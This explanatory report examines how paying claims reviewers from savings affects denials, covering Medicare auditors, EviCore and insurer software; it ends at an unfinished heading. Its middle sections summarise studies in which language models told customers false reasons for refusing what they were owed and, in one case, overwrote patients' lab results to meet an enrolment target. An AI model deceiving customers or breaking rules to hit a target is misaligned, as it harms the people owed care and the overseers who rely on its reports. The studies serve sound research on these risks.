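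In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested its automatic approval model and found that reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to committee minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. Those denials may well have been correct, but the original review could also have missed evidence in a patient's favour, and there is no mention of a check for that in the quoted minutes. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

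A hurried reviewer has less chance to find what the software left out. Another UnitedHealthcare tool, which points clinicians to the relevant evidence in a file, cut six to ten minutes from each review in internal tests. When committee members asked about bias, staff told them that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. CVS projected in 2019 that one division would receive 16 percent more requests and have 9 percent fewer reviewers, or about 28 percent more requests per reviewer before subtracting any requests that software approved alone.

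There is little evidence on whether reviewers correct the software or follow it. CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that reviewers could see the software's results but had no instructions to rely on them. The subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals for staying close to an algorithm's recommendations. In one 2019 case, naviHealth's algorithm projected that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and according to the patient's lawyer, the company ended coverage on the 17th day.

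These examples suggest that people follow the software, but they can't prove it. A reviewer who independently agrees with a recommendation leaves the same record as one who accepts it without opening the file. A high agreement rate in a vendor's monthly report is therefore little evidence either way. To distinguish the two, researchers would need an experiment in which reviewers read the same files with different recommendations.

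Managers can also add pressure. In January 2022 a CVS manager replied to an employee whose goals included how often cases went to a doctor. The subcommittee took the reply to mean that CVS would judge its success in avoiding unnecessary referrals by how often doctors denied the referred cases. Under such a measure, a referral looks unnecessary when the doctor approves the case.

### Which test score decides on a release

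In late 2019 CVS staff presented test results for the inpatient model, which would approve some requests automatically and leave the rest to people. They had tested it at two settings, "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals". For Medicare Advantage, the savings setting gained about $3.6 million, while the approvals setting lost more than $400,000. The difference came from what CVS called mistakes, which were requests the model approved but staff thought it should have denied. The mistake rate was 1.5 percent at the savings setting and 2.1 percent at the approvals setting.

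CVS then focused on the savings setting, though it told the subcommittee that it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. It began using the model in 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities. Valid requests that the model failed to approve didn't count as mistakes. Counting only wrongful approvals makes the stricter version look more accurate. A person still decides the requests that the model doesn't approve, but the patient waits longer and the reviewer may refuse.

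A vendor could truthfully advertise very different scores from the same honest test. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, comparing their answers with reference answers built on rules from claims experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95 percent of individual rule judgments right, but it got every rule right in only 37 percent of claims. Its decisions on whether to pay were right for 80 percent of all claims and 74 percent of medical claims. Human experts got about 97 percent of payment decisions right on a sample. Across the six models, 48 to 67 percent of claims had the right final decision but at least one wrong rule judgment, which matters if that judgment becomes the reason in a denial letter. Real files are also messier than these synthetic ones.

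Economic theory offers some help to a buyer who can't see how a system is built. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a client who pays a company to train a classifier. The client can't see how much training data the company uses, but can measure accuracy on its own test cases.

Suppose a client has $1 million to spend on a model. A company can make one that is about 84 percent accurate for $100,000, or one that is about 88 percent accurate for $400,000. The cheaper model is more profitable under a flat fee, and also if the client pays in proportion to accuracy, because the better model earns $40,000 more but costs $300,000 more to make. Now suppose the client pays the full $1 million if the model scores at least 86 percent on a test, and nothing otherwise. If the cheaper model has a 20 percent chance of passing and the better one has a 90 percent chance,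 the company expects a profit of $100,000 from the cheaper model and $500,000 from the better one. Saig and colleagues prove that such a pass mark gets the most accuracy from a fixed budget, provided that accuracy improves with data in a fairly regular way.

The proof assumes that the client has reliable answers for its test cases. In claims review, there is no reliable answer for an unappealed denial until someone re-reads it. The proof also assumes that the builder can cheat only by doing too little work, but a vendor paid from savings can also choose which mistakes to make. Software that is 88 percent accurate makes 120 mistakes in 1,000 requests. At a 25 percent fee, those mistakes earn the vendor nothing if they are all wrongful approvals, but up to $120,000 if they are all wrongful denials of $4,000 requests. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, so a buyer using this idea needs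 a separate pass mark for wrongful denials. The buyer also needs to repeat the test, because the vendor keeps running the software and can change it after it passes.

### How a system can drift without bad intent

Wrongful denials can increase even if nobody wants them to. Suppose a team tries a new version of its software every quarter and keeps it if reported savings go up. The old version led to 100 denials per thousand requests, and the new one leads to 104. The four extra denials are of valid $4,000 requests, and nobody appeals them. The team sees $16,000 more in savings and no new errors, so it keeps the new version. If denials rise by 4 percent every quarter for two years, they end up 37 percent higher, even though each version passed its tests.

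Some new versions will also catch more real waste, and the savings figure can't distinguish that from wrongful denials. An outsider could run the discarded and chosen versions on files that independent doctors have already judged. The comparison would show whether the team kept picking versions that wrongly denied more claims.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect of repeatedly keeping what works commercially. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write election messages, social media posts and sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

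Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across five kinds of harm, both models and both training methods. Under the simpler method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, a relative increase of 57 percent but still a small share. The same training raised Qwen's sales win rate by only 0.08 percentage points, so the harm wasn't simply a tradeoff for more sales. On social media, false content from Qwen almost tripled to 4.8 percent under the other method, while Llama's fell under both.

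A later experiment points the other way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on customer-service conversations that ended as the company preferred, with the customer refused something they were owed. With a business incentive in its prompt, the model lied in 51 percent of test conversations before training and 52 percent afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on honest outcomes cut the figure to 40 percent. But the training runs were small, and only about 10 percent of the original conversations ended as the company preferred, so the model had few examples to learn from.

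It's uncertain how reliably training for a business result makes a model less honest. The route to harm is more direct in claims review. A sales model's false statement increases sales only if it persuades someone, while a scoring model that denies more requests raises measured savings without any false statement.

### AI agents with a target to meet

The fee can also influence the software through its instructions. An AI system has no information about how its vendor earns money unless someone supplies it, but a vendor might well write a savings goal into a prompt. The customer-service study tested this on 18 models in eight fields, including health insurance claims. The researchers first checked that the model could identify that the customer was owed something, then privately gave it a business reason to prefer another outcome. Without such a reason, models made false claims in at most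 2.1 percent of conversations. With one, the average was about 25 percent, rising to about 69 percent when the prompt included explicit instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

With only the business incentive, GPT-5.5 never made a false claim, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in more than half of its conversations. A vendor that picks its model by comparing savings could unknowingly choose one that makes false claims. But these were conversations with simulated customers, so the results are more relevant to software that explains denials to patients than to software that scores files.

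Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models office tasks with performance targets that conflicted with rules. Nineteen of the 40 scenarios concerned health care or drug trials. One of these set a target of inviting at least 50 eligible patients a day to a trial when only 30 of 55 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as data-entry errors and overwrote them. Grok 4.20 broke rules in 62.8 percent of runs, nine of the 12 models broke them in at least a quarter, and Claude Opus 4.7 never broke them. Every run included a target, however, so the experiment can't show how many violations the targets caused. Li and colleagues also warn against treating these rates as estimates for real deployments.

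*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same workplace tasks with and without pressure. The models could finish each task only by breaking a rule, such as one against touching a claim held for fraud review. Telling them not to stop until the work was done, and prompting them again when they stopped, raised the violation rate for rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. In nearly all of those violations under pressure, the model had already opened the document containing the rule. However, the pressure was to finish the task, which in a claims office could push software towards approving claims as easily as towards denying them.

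The more useful finding for a buyer is that, without the added pressure, models broke a rule in 32.2 percent of runs when it was in an internal document, but in only 4.7 percent when the user stated the same rule in the instructions. Coverage rules are usually in long policy manuals, so a buyer can ask whether the vendor's prompt includes the rules that apply to each request or only their location.

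## What happened when Medicare paid auditors a share of what they recovered?

Since 2005, Medicare has paid private firms called Recovery Audit Contractors (RACs) a share of the money they recover by auditing claims that traditional Medicare has already paid. Medicare has published enough about the results to test some of the concerns about savings-based pay. A RAC's overpayment finding is the equivalent of a denial.

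### From a trial to a national programme

The trial ran from 2005 to 2008 in a few states and corrected about $1 billion in improper payments, nearly all of them overpayments. Congress made the programme permanent in 2006, before the trial ended, and told Medicare to extend it to every state by 2010. CMS's *Appendices* to its 2022 report to Congress reprint the law, which lets Medicare pay the auditors "only from amounts recovered". Congress would therefore have to change the law before Medicare could pay them a flat fee.

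Four firms won the contracts, one for each region. In *Monitoring for Waste* (2023), the economist Maggie Shi reports that their fees were 9 to 12.5 percent of each corrected payment. An audit of a hospital stay usually began with software that flagged suspicious claims. A nurse or medical coder then requested and read the patient's record. In 2011, 57 percent of these manual reviews found nothing to correct, 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent found that Medicare had paid too little.

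Firms that earned money only from corrections still passed more than half of the files they had chosen to read. Medicare also restricted what they could audit and had their work checked, which may partly explain this.

The auditors' share has probably risen since then. In fiscal 2022, they received $72.9 million on $506.7 million of corrections, or about 14 percent. This is an average rather than a contract rate, and some of the fees may be for corrections from earlier years.

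### The fight over short hospital stays

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based on the diagnosis and treatment, not the length of stay. Short stays brought in about twice as much, relative to their cost, as longer ones. In 2011 Medicare began letting the auditors challenge hospital stays as unnecessary. Between 2010 and 2012, audits rose by 537 percent and the money reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion, so the amount reclaimed per audit roughly doubled.

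Firms paid a percentage are likely to pursue large payments like these, but Medicare had also pointed the auditors towards short stays because it thought many were wasteful. The growth alone therefore doesn't show that the fee misdirected them.

Auditors and hospitals often disputed how the hospital should have classified the patient, not whether the patient needed care. Someone with chest pain can spend the night as an inpatient or under observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care. The doctor has to choose before knowing how the patient will do, while the auditor could read the file up to three years later.

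This delay also made denials expensive for hospitals. They had only one year from the date of treatment to submit a claim, so by the time an auditor denied an inpatient claim, it was often too late to bill for outpatient care instead. CMS acknowledged this problem in its *Recovery Audit Program Improvements*, a list of complaints and promised changes. Suppose Medicare had paid $6,000 for an inpatient stay and would have paid $2,000 for observation. The overpayment was arguably $4,000, but the hospital lost the whole $6,000. At a 10 percent fee, the auditor earned $600 instead of $400.

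Snell, in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, reports that providers appealed 500,629 claims in fiscal 2013, or 30.7 percent of all overpayment findings. Medicare has five levels of appeal, in this order: the contractor that processes Medicare's claims, an independent contractor, an administrative law judge, a review board and a federal court. The administrative law judges are supposed to decide within 90 days, but their backlog grew so large that their office stopped assigning most new cases in July 2013. The American Hospital Association sued, and in 2018 a federal court ordered the government to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022.

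Medicare also tried to reduce disputes with hospitals. In 2013 it stopped auditors from challenging the necessity of a stay if the patient had spent two midnights in the hospital. In August 2014 it offered to return part of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals, and Shi uses 68 percent as the share returned. It also paused the hospital-stay audits that year and restarted them in late 2015 under tighter limits.

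### How the same appeals supported opposite conclusions

About nine in ten of the Medicare auditors' denials stood, but hospitals often won when someone other than the auditor reviewed the file. The table shows both measures, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Appeals counted | Won by providers, fully or partly | Reversals as a share of all denials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
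| Fiscal 2013 | All levels | 18.1% | About 9% | Snell |
| 2019 | First level | 56% | About 32% | RACmonitor |
| Fiscal 2022 | First level | 42% | About 12% or 22% | CMS |

RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*, a trade-publication commentary openly critical of the auditors, reports 35,000 denials and almost 20,000 first-level appeals for 2019.

The 2022 row has two percentages because Medicare decides many appeals in a later year than the denial. Providers won 24,269 first-level appeals that year, equal to 12 percent of the 208,770 claims on which Medicare collected money and 22 percent of the 109,348 improper payments that the auditors newly identified by reading records. Those reversals were worth $115.7 million, equal to a quarter of the $464.7 million collected.

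As in Medicare Advantage, none of these percentages measures how many denials were wrongful. Medicare's nine-in-ten figure counts every unappealed denial as correct, but a hospital may not appeal a wrongful denial because a $300 claim isn't worth a day of staff time. The hospitals' figure covers only the cases they chose to appeal.

The 2013 figure also counts a claim once for each level of appeal it goes through. A hospital that loses twice and then wins before a judge adds one win and two losses to the statistics. About 151,000 of the 836,849 appeals, or 18.1 percent, ended in reversals. If each reversal concerned a different claim, providers won on about 30 percent of the claims they appealed. The eventual share may have been higher, because many cases were still waiting for a judge. A hospital that later accepted the settlement got much of its money back without a reversal.

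Providers could also point to judges' rulings at the third level of appeal. RACmonitor's *OIG Admits its Own Error Rate* cites a 2012 inspector general's report that found judges overturned 56 percent of the second-level Medicare decisions they reviewed. In fiscal 2022, judges closed 8,764 RAC claims. Providers won at least part of 30 percent of them, and another quarter were dismissed. Excluding dismissals, the share providers won was 40 percent.

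Providers' success rates varied widely even at the first level of appeal. In 2022, they ranged from 17 to 69 percent across the 28 combinations of claims contractor and claim type that CMS lists. Some auditors probably made more mistakes than others, but the contractors may also have applied different standards, and some kinds of claim are easier to win by supplying a missing document.

### What auditing saved

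Appeals show how often providers won back money, but not how the audits changed the care hospitals provided. To study this, Shi compared hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between audit regions. In 2011, for example, a hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited, while its neighbours in Kansas, which were audited by a different firm, averaged 5.42 percent.

For the main comparison, Shi followed hospitals within 100 miles of a border from 2007 to 2015. An auditor might target a hospital because its admissions were already changing, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in the same state. The heavily audited hospitals and their neighbours had followed similar trends before 2011.

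Raising the audit rate by one percentage point in 2011, a large increase equal to 46 percent of the usual rate, reduced Medicare admissions by 1.1 percent that year and by 1.9 percent in 2012 and 2013. Admissions of two days or less fell by 4.6 percent by 2012, while longer stays fell much less, and that change wasn't statistically significant. Total admissions fell by an average of 1.5 percent over 2011–2015, which also wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for the yearly pattern and for short stays than for the five-year average.

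The table gives Shi's estimates of the total effects, until 2015, of one extra percentage point of auditing at a hospital. The estimates depend on how much disputed money Medicare gave back in the 2014 settlement.

| Estimate | Medicare returned 68% of reclaimed payments | Medicare kept all reclaimed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Medicare | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money recovered from past claims | $232,000 | $721,000 |
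| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar spent | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospital costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals avoided. In the first column, a buyer that counted only recovered money would see a return of about $2.60 per dollar and miss the other $21. The auditors earned nothing from deterrence, and each avoided admission left them one fewer claim to challenge. Garoupa and Klerman described this weakness in private enforcement.

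Extending these results to all hospitals, Shi estimates that the programme saved Medicare $9.28 billion between 2011 and 2015, but acknowledges that the estimate relies on fairly strong assumptions. The net saving was probably smaller than the fall in inpatient payments, because Medicare still had to pay an outpatient bill when a hospital replaced an admission with observation.

Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 for each extra point of auditing, then fell back after about a year. Shi takes this as a sign that hospitals mostly spent the money on one-off improvements, not on arguing with auditors. In 2012, hospitals were 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade software that checks whether an admission meets the insurer's rules. Admissions stayed low in 2014 and 2015, when there were far fewer audits. Hospitals may have kept using the software or worried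 that auditors would return, since Medicare had called the pause temporary and auditors could review claims up to three years old.

### Patients who arrived around midnight

Shi used the two-midnights rule to find out whether the missing admissions harmed patients. A patient who reaches the emergency department at 11.30 pm on Monday passes a second midnight in hospital after 24 and a half hours. One who arrives an hour later, at 12.30 am on Tuesday, must stay 47 and a half hours to do so. The second patient is therefore much more likely to have a stay that auditors can challenge, although arriving an hour later has little to do with how ill someone is.

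Shi compared Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after, using data from before and after the rule took effect. With the rule in place, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, relative to those who arrived before. For patients in the middle of the range of predicted severity, the drop was up to 5 points, or about 25 percent. Neither these patients nor the group as a whole returned to hospital more often within 30 days. Shi also found no sign that hospitals were recording false arrival times to get around the rule.

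The result suggests that auditing discouraged admissions of little medical value, but hospitals didn't send these patients home, as the use of observation rose by the same 0.7 points. Many of the patients probably stayed in the same building, so the comparison shows that observation was a safe substitute for admission, not that they could have gone without hospital care. Counting return visits also misses some harms. For example, time under observation doesn't count towards the three inpatient days that traditional Medicare normally requires before it covers a nursing facility, so a patient could face a large bill without returning to hospital.

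The Florida records didn't include deaths after discharge. A broader analysis of Medicare claims found no increase in return visits or deaths within 30 days, but Shi treats this result as only suggestive because claims are an unreliable way to identify emergency visits.

Shi measures the effect of more auditing but doesn't compare contingency fees with other ways of paying auditors, since all four firms earned a percentage of what they recovered. Some firms audited less than others, and Shi mentions lower fees and differences in the firms' backgrounds as possible reasons (one was mainly a debt collector, another a data analysis company), but doesn't test either. A firm on a flat fee might have deterred just as many admissions if it had done the same number of audits, but the contingency fee may have given the firms a reason to do so many.

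The study also doesn't measure how many individual denials were correct. Hospitals have a reason to admit fewer patients even if they expect auditors to reject valid claims. The lack of measured harm is reassuring about the admissions that hospitals gave up, but it doesn't show that auditors were right to take back payments for past admissions.

### The contract repairs, one by one

Medicare has changed the auditors' contracts several times in response to complaints from providers. CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* from April 2025 contains the most recent terms and covers three of the five current audit regions. CMS lists separate statements from 2021 and 2023 for the other two.

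In the trial, an auditor had to repay its fee only if the provider won at the first level of appeal. The national programme extended this rule to every level, and the 2025 terms keep it that way. In fiscal 2022, providers won appeals on 24,269 claims at the first level and another 7,123 at the second or third. Under the trial's rule, auditors could have kept their fees on those 7,123 claims. The 2025 terms also reduce the fee if Medicare settles a dispute for less than the full amount.

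Medicare used to pay auditors their fee as soon as it recovered the money, even if the provider was appealing. Since October 2016, according to CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2016), auditors have had to wait until the second level of appeal is over. The 2025 terms keep this rule and let the auditor bill earlier only if the provider misses the deadline for appealing. An auditor can still collect its fee before a judge hears the case, but has to repay it if the judge sides with the provider.

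In May 2015 CMS began requiring auditors to be right at least 95 percent of the time, measured by an independent contractor that re-examines a sample of their decisions. An auditor that fell short would be allowed to request fewer medical records, giving it fewer chances to earn fees. CMS also required auditors to lose fewer than 10 percent of first-level appeals, not counting denials for missing documents and claims that providers corrected during the appeal. An auditor that missed this target would have to follow a correction plan, which could include fewer record requests or a halt to some kinds of review.

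The 2025 terms keep both numbers but describe them as expectations. If an auditor performs poorly, CMS may cut record requests, withdraw approval for an audit topic or end the contract, all "at its discretion". The 2015 rule was stricter because accuracy below 95 percent automatically led to fewer requests.

The 2025 terms add 0.2 percentage points to an auditor's fee for each point of accuracy above 95 percent, and 0.1 points for each point its win rate in first-level appeals exceeds 90 percent. Each of these bonuses can reach one point. An auditor can also earn up to 1.5 points for reviewing recent claims, which is more than the bonus for perfect accuracy.

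The accuracy bonus applies to the auditor's fees on all its findings, so each mistake costs the auditor more than the bonus's small size suggests. Suppose an auditor on a 13 percent base fee denies 1,000 claims of $1,000 each, 30 of them wrongly, and the accuracy check covers only denials. At 97 percent accuracy, the bonus raises its fee to 13.4 percent, or $134,000. If it wrongly denies ten more claims, worth $10,000, and nobody appeals, its accuracy falls to 96 percent and its total fees fall by about $600, to $133,400.

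That protection depends on the check catching the mistakes. If it catches only half of them, the ten extra denials raise the auditor's income by about $400. Below 95 percent accuracy, the auditor has no bonus to lose, so the same ten denials bring in $1,300. An auditor with a poor record therefore has less to lose from another mistake than one with a good record, unless CMS uses its power to cut the auditor's work.

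In 2015, CMS addressed the rebilling problem by giving auditors only six months from the date of treatment to question whether a patient should have been an inpatient, if the hospital had billed within three months. Since 2016 it has also let auditors request more records from providers with high denial rates than from those with low ones, and the 2025 terms keep this adjustment. It rewards careful billing, but could also lead to more audits for a provider with many wrongful denials.

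Auditors must now wait 30 days before sending a denial for collection, so that the provider can discuss it with them. They must also try to contact the provider again before denying a claim for missing documents. If part of a claim was valid, they earn a fee only on the part Medicare takes back. They must be a full party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge, so they can no longer leave others to defend all of their decisions.

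The 2025 terms also restrict how auditors use AI and review claims, which limits what the fee can influence, whatever percentage the auditor earns. CMS must approve any proposed use of AI, and software that helps with billing codes can only guide a certified human coder. Auditors may deny a claim without a person reading the record only when they are certain that Medicare paid wrongly. Even then, they usually must cite a written rule, though CMS can allow exceptions for obvious errors. A licensed medical professional must make any decision about medical necessity.

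### What happened after the repairs

The overpayments Medicare collected fell 87 percent, from $3.65 billion in fiscal 2013 to $464.7 million in fiscal 2022. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that the auditors identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal 2024. Savings identified aren't the same measure as overpayments collected, but the programme is clearly much smaller than it was.

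Of the $464.7 million recovered in 2022, Medicare had $220.7 million left after first-level reversals, repayments to underpaid providers, auditors' fees and CMS's own costs. Later reversals would reduce that amount further, and it excludes any savings from deterrence.

The five regions' official accuracy scores in 2022 ranged from 96.8 to 98.9 percent, all above the 95 percent minimum. Yet providers won 42 percent of their first-level appeals, and at least 17 percent in every group that CMS lists. These figures don't prove that the auditors broke the 10 percent limit, because some of the appeals they lost didn't count toward it. But even 12 reversals per hundred claims collected is far more than the one to three mistakes per hundred that the accuracy scores imply.

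New documents could explain much of the gap. An auditor can correctly reject a file with a missing page and still lose the appeal when the hospital finds the page. The people who check accuracy may also be more inclined to agree with the auditor than the people who hear appeals. If the accuracy check includes files where the auditor found nothing wrong, those easier decisions would raise the score too. A buyer would need to know which explanation is right before treating 98 percent accuracy as evidence that few denials are wrongful.

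It's also hard to tell how much the contract changes contributed to this. The two-midnights rule had already stopped auditors from challenging many hospital stays in 2013, and audits were far below their peak by 2015, before auditors had to wait for their fees. By then, hospitals had become more careful about admissions, which left less to recover. CMS had also told the auditors to review more types of claim. By 2022, inpatient hospital stays made up only a quarter of the overpayments collected.

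The type of work auditors do has also changed. MedPAC describes current audit topics as well defined, with examples such as drugs from multi-dose vials and hip braces replaced too early. These topics leave less room for judgment than deciding whether a patient with chest pain needed to be admitted. Auditors must also skip claims that went through Medicare's prior authorization process, which has grown since 2017.

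Traditional Medicare's improper payment rate fell from 12.7 percent in fiscal 2012 to 6.6 percent in fiscal 2025. The auditors may have helped, but most of the decline came while they were recovering much less than at their peak. Medicare was also changing its billing checks and approval rules during that time.

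## What is known about firms that private insurers pay from savings?

Medicare publishes what its auditors earn and how often providers win appeals against them, but private insurers publish much less about the firms they hire. Most of the evidence on these firms therefore comes from journalists, lawsuits and a few public records, and it mainly concerns EviCore and MultiPlan, now called Claritev. EviCore decides prior authorization requests, and under some contracts it keeps part of what insurers would otherwise have spent. MultiPlan recommends how much to pay doctors and hospitals outside an insurer's network, and usually earns a percentage of the reduction.

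### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore reviews requests for scans, cancer treatment, heart procedures and other specialised care. It works for more than 100 insurers, and its reviews cover about 100 million people. The insurer Cigna has owned it since 2018. In 2024 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation of EviCore, drawing on internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews.

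EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval and immediately approves those with high scores. Nurses and doctors compare the rest with EviCore's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can deny a request. Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial" because EviCore can change the score needed for automatic approval. Former employees gave 75 and 95 percent as examples of this cut-off. Raising it sends more requests to review.

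Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests. The algorithm scores 600 of them above 95 percent, 250 between 75 and 95 percent (averaging 88), and 150 below 75 percent (averaging 60). If the scores accurately predict approval and the cut-off is 75 percent, reviewers see the 150 lowest-scoring requests and deny 40 percent of them, or 60. If EviCore raises the cut-off to 95 percent, reviewers also see the middle 250 and deny 12 percent of those, or 30. Denials rise by half, from 60 to 90, even though reviewers still make every denial and are no stricter than before.

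Some of the 30 extra denials would stop unnecessary scans. A former account executive told ProPublica that people can spot grey areas that the algorithm misses. But reviewers also make mistakes, especially when rushed. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018 and left after nine months, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. An insurer that checked only the share of reviewed requests denied would miss the extra denials, because that share falls from 40 to 22.5 percent.

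### What EviCore gains from more reviews

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate to review requests, and others sign risk contracts. In ProPublica's example, an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore takes over those bills and holds the cost to $9 million, it keeps the remaining $1 million or, under some contracts, splits it with the insurer. A former executive said profit margins were far higher on risk contracts.

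Which cut-off earns EviCore more depends on the contract. Suppose each of the 1,000 requests is for a $1,000 scan and each review costs EviCore $40. Raising the cut-off from 75 to 95 percent adds 250 reviews, which cost $10,000. EviCore loses that money if it is paid a flat rate per request. Under a risk contract, it also avoids paying $30,000 for 30 scans, so it gains $20,000, provided no appeals succeed and the patients don't get another test paid for from the same budget.

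If EviCore's budget covers only MRI scans, EviCore doesn't pay for a hospital stay that results from a refused scan. It would bear more of that cost under a contract covering all of a patient's heart or cancer care. It isn't clear how broad EviCore's budgets usually are, or how much of its business comes from risk contracts.

EviCore had a reason to raise the cut-off under flat-rate contracts too. Several former employees said the company sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when savings were too low to prove its value. One of them, who worked on the technology, described pressure from business leaders to show enough impact to justify the contracts. EviCore promised insurers that each dollar they spent on its services would cut their medical and other costs by three dollars. Its salespeople also boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials.

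An insurer that pays a flat $1 million a year would therefore expect $3 million in savings. If EviCore had produced only $2 million by autumn, it could lose the contract unless it found more. So a flat rate doesn't remove the incentive to deny, though it probably weakens it. Once EviCore reaches the promised $3 million, further denials benefit it little under a flat rate but still add to its profit under a risk contract.

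A former employee who worked with data said that Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Insurers could also ask EviCore to approve more cases when doctors or employers complained about rejections. Aetna didn't directly answer ProPublica's question about these plans, but said that it never automates medical necessity denials. Cigna didn't respond to the question. If the former employees are right, two patients with identical files could have different chances of denial because their insurers chose different settings.

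Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by the payment terms, and questioned whether a contract that rewards lower claims payments could produce the objective reviews that the law requires.

### Denial rates and falling requests

Arkansas requires companies to publish their denial rates. According to ProPublica's analysis, EviCore has fully or partly refused almost 20 percent of requests there since 2021, compared with about 7 percent for Medicare Advantage plans nationally in 2022.

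This comparison doesn't show that EviCore is almost three times as strict, because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that insurers already suspect of overuse, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers everything those plans require approval for. The patients, rules and years also differ. EviCore's rate in Arkansas is close to the 18 percent that KFF found for the largest Affordable Care Act insurers. A fairer test would compare similar requests under EviCore's flat-rate and risk contracts.

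Vermont's Medicaid programme used EviCore to review requests for heart and radiology scans. In slides for a 2019 meeting, EviCore reported denial rates for cardiac imaging that ranged from almost 15 percent in one quarter to 6.1 percent in another. Changes in the cut-off could cause swings like this, but so could a small number of requests or a different mix of them.

Radiology requests also fell by 16 percent, to 3,629, and cardiology requests fell by 38 percent in little more than a year. An EviCore executive told Kansas legislators that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests once they know the company is watching, which is the same deterrence Shi found among hospitals. Cigna says EviCore also teaches doctors about the latest evidence. Doctors told ProPublica that they give up on legitimate requests too, because EviCore is so difficult to fight.

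The drop in requests fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients whose doctors stopped asking. Under a risk contract, EviCore would profit either way, because every scan a doctor doesn't request leaves more money in the budget. ProPublica doesn't report how Vermont paid EviCore. The state's Medicaid agency said it didn't consider the company's recommendations unfair or unsound. The agency later stopped requiring approval for advanced imaging and ended the contract.

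### EviCore's reply and the strength of the evidence

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses the latest medical evidence to ensure that patients get the care they need and avoid what they don't. It made several more specific points:

- EviCore uses algorithms in some programmes, but "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors.
- The teams that develop the algorithms and contract with clients work separately from the reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest.
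- Doctors can appeal, and EviCore monitors the results to improve its decisions.
- Better care and less waste naturally produce savings, which lower patients' costs and limit premium increases.

EviCore also said that it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. It said it updates the guidelines regularly, using published studies and input from professional societies, and that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information.

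The company's chief medical officer, Eric Gratias, had made a broader case to Rhode Island regulators in a slide presentation, *Reimagining Prior Authorization* (2022). He argued that medical knowledge grows too fast for doctors to keep up with. Specialists advise against routine PET scans, an expensive kind of imaging, to monitor patients without symptoms. Yet in a 2015 study he cited, 39 percent of doctors used PET/CT to monitor more than half of their patients. He also called for more automation.

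Most of this reply is compatible with what the former employees said. Software that can only approve requests still affects the number of denials, because every request it doesn't approve goes to someone who can deny it. Keeping reviewers away from the contracts may stop them from thinking about money, but the cut-off still determines which files they see. Cigna didn't mention any separation between the people who develop the algorithm and those who deal with clients.

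A former employee in the radiation oncology programme said executives would ask for closer attention to the guidelines for a particular client because "we're not showing savings". This contradicts EviCore's statement that it treats all clients alike.

The evidence for the adjustable cut-off comes largely from five former employees, and almost everyone who spoke to the reporters did so anonymously. The former employees' accounts agree, and Cigna didn't dispute in its published answers that the cut-off can change. But the investigation doesn't give the date of any change along with the denial rates before and after it, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect was.

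In a 2018 audit, CMS concluded that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients of a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer. EviCore retrained its staff. In 2024 Connecticut fined the company $16,000 for more than 77 violations in a review of 196 files. ProPublica doesn't link either finding to the cut-off or to risk contracts, and no court or regulator appears to have tested the former employees' account since.

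Lawsuits put little pressure on EviCore either. In 2021 the company twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination for John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio welder covered by an employer's plan. The examination typically costs about $3,500. EviCore later approved a $315 stress test instead, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after taking it. Of four heart specialists ProPublica consulted, three considered the catheter examination appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test. The family's lawyer sued EviCore and the insurer, then dropped both from the case. Under the federal law that governs such plans, an insurer that loses owes only the cost of the treatment, so a wrongful denial in a case like this would cost it about the same $3,500 that it had saved.

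### How a high bill raises MultiPlan's fee

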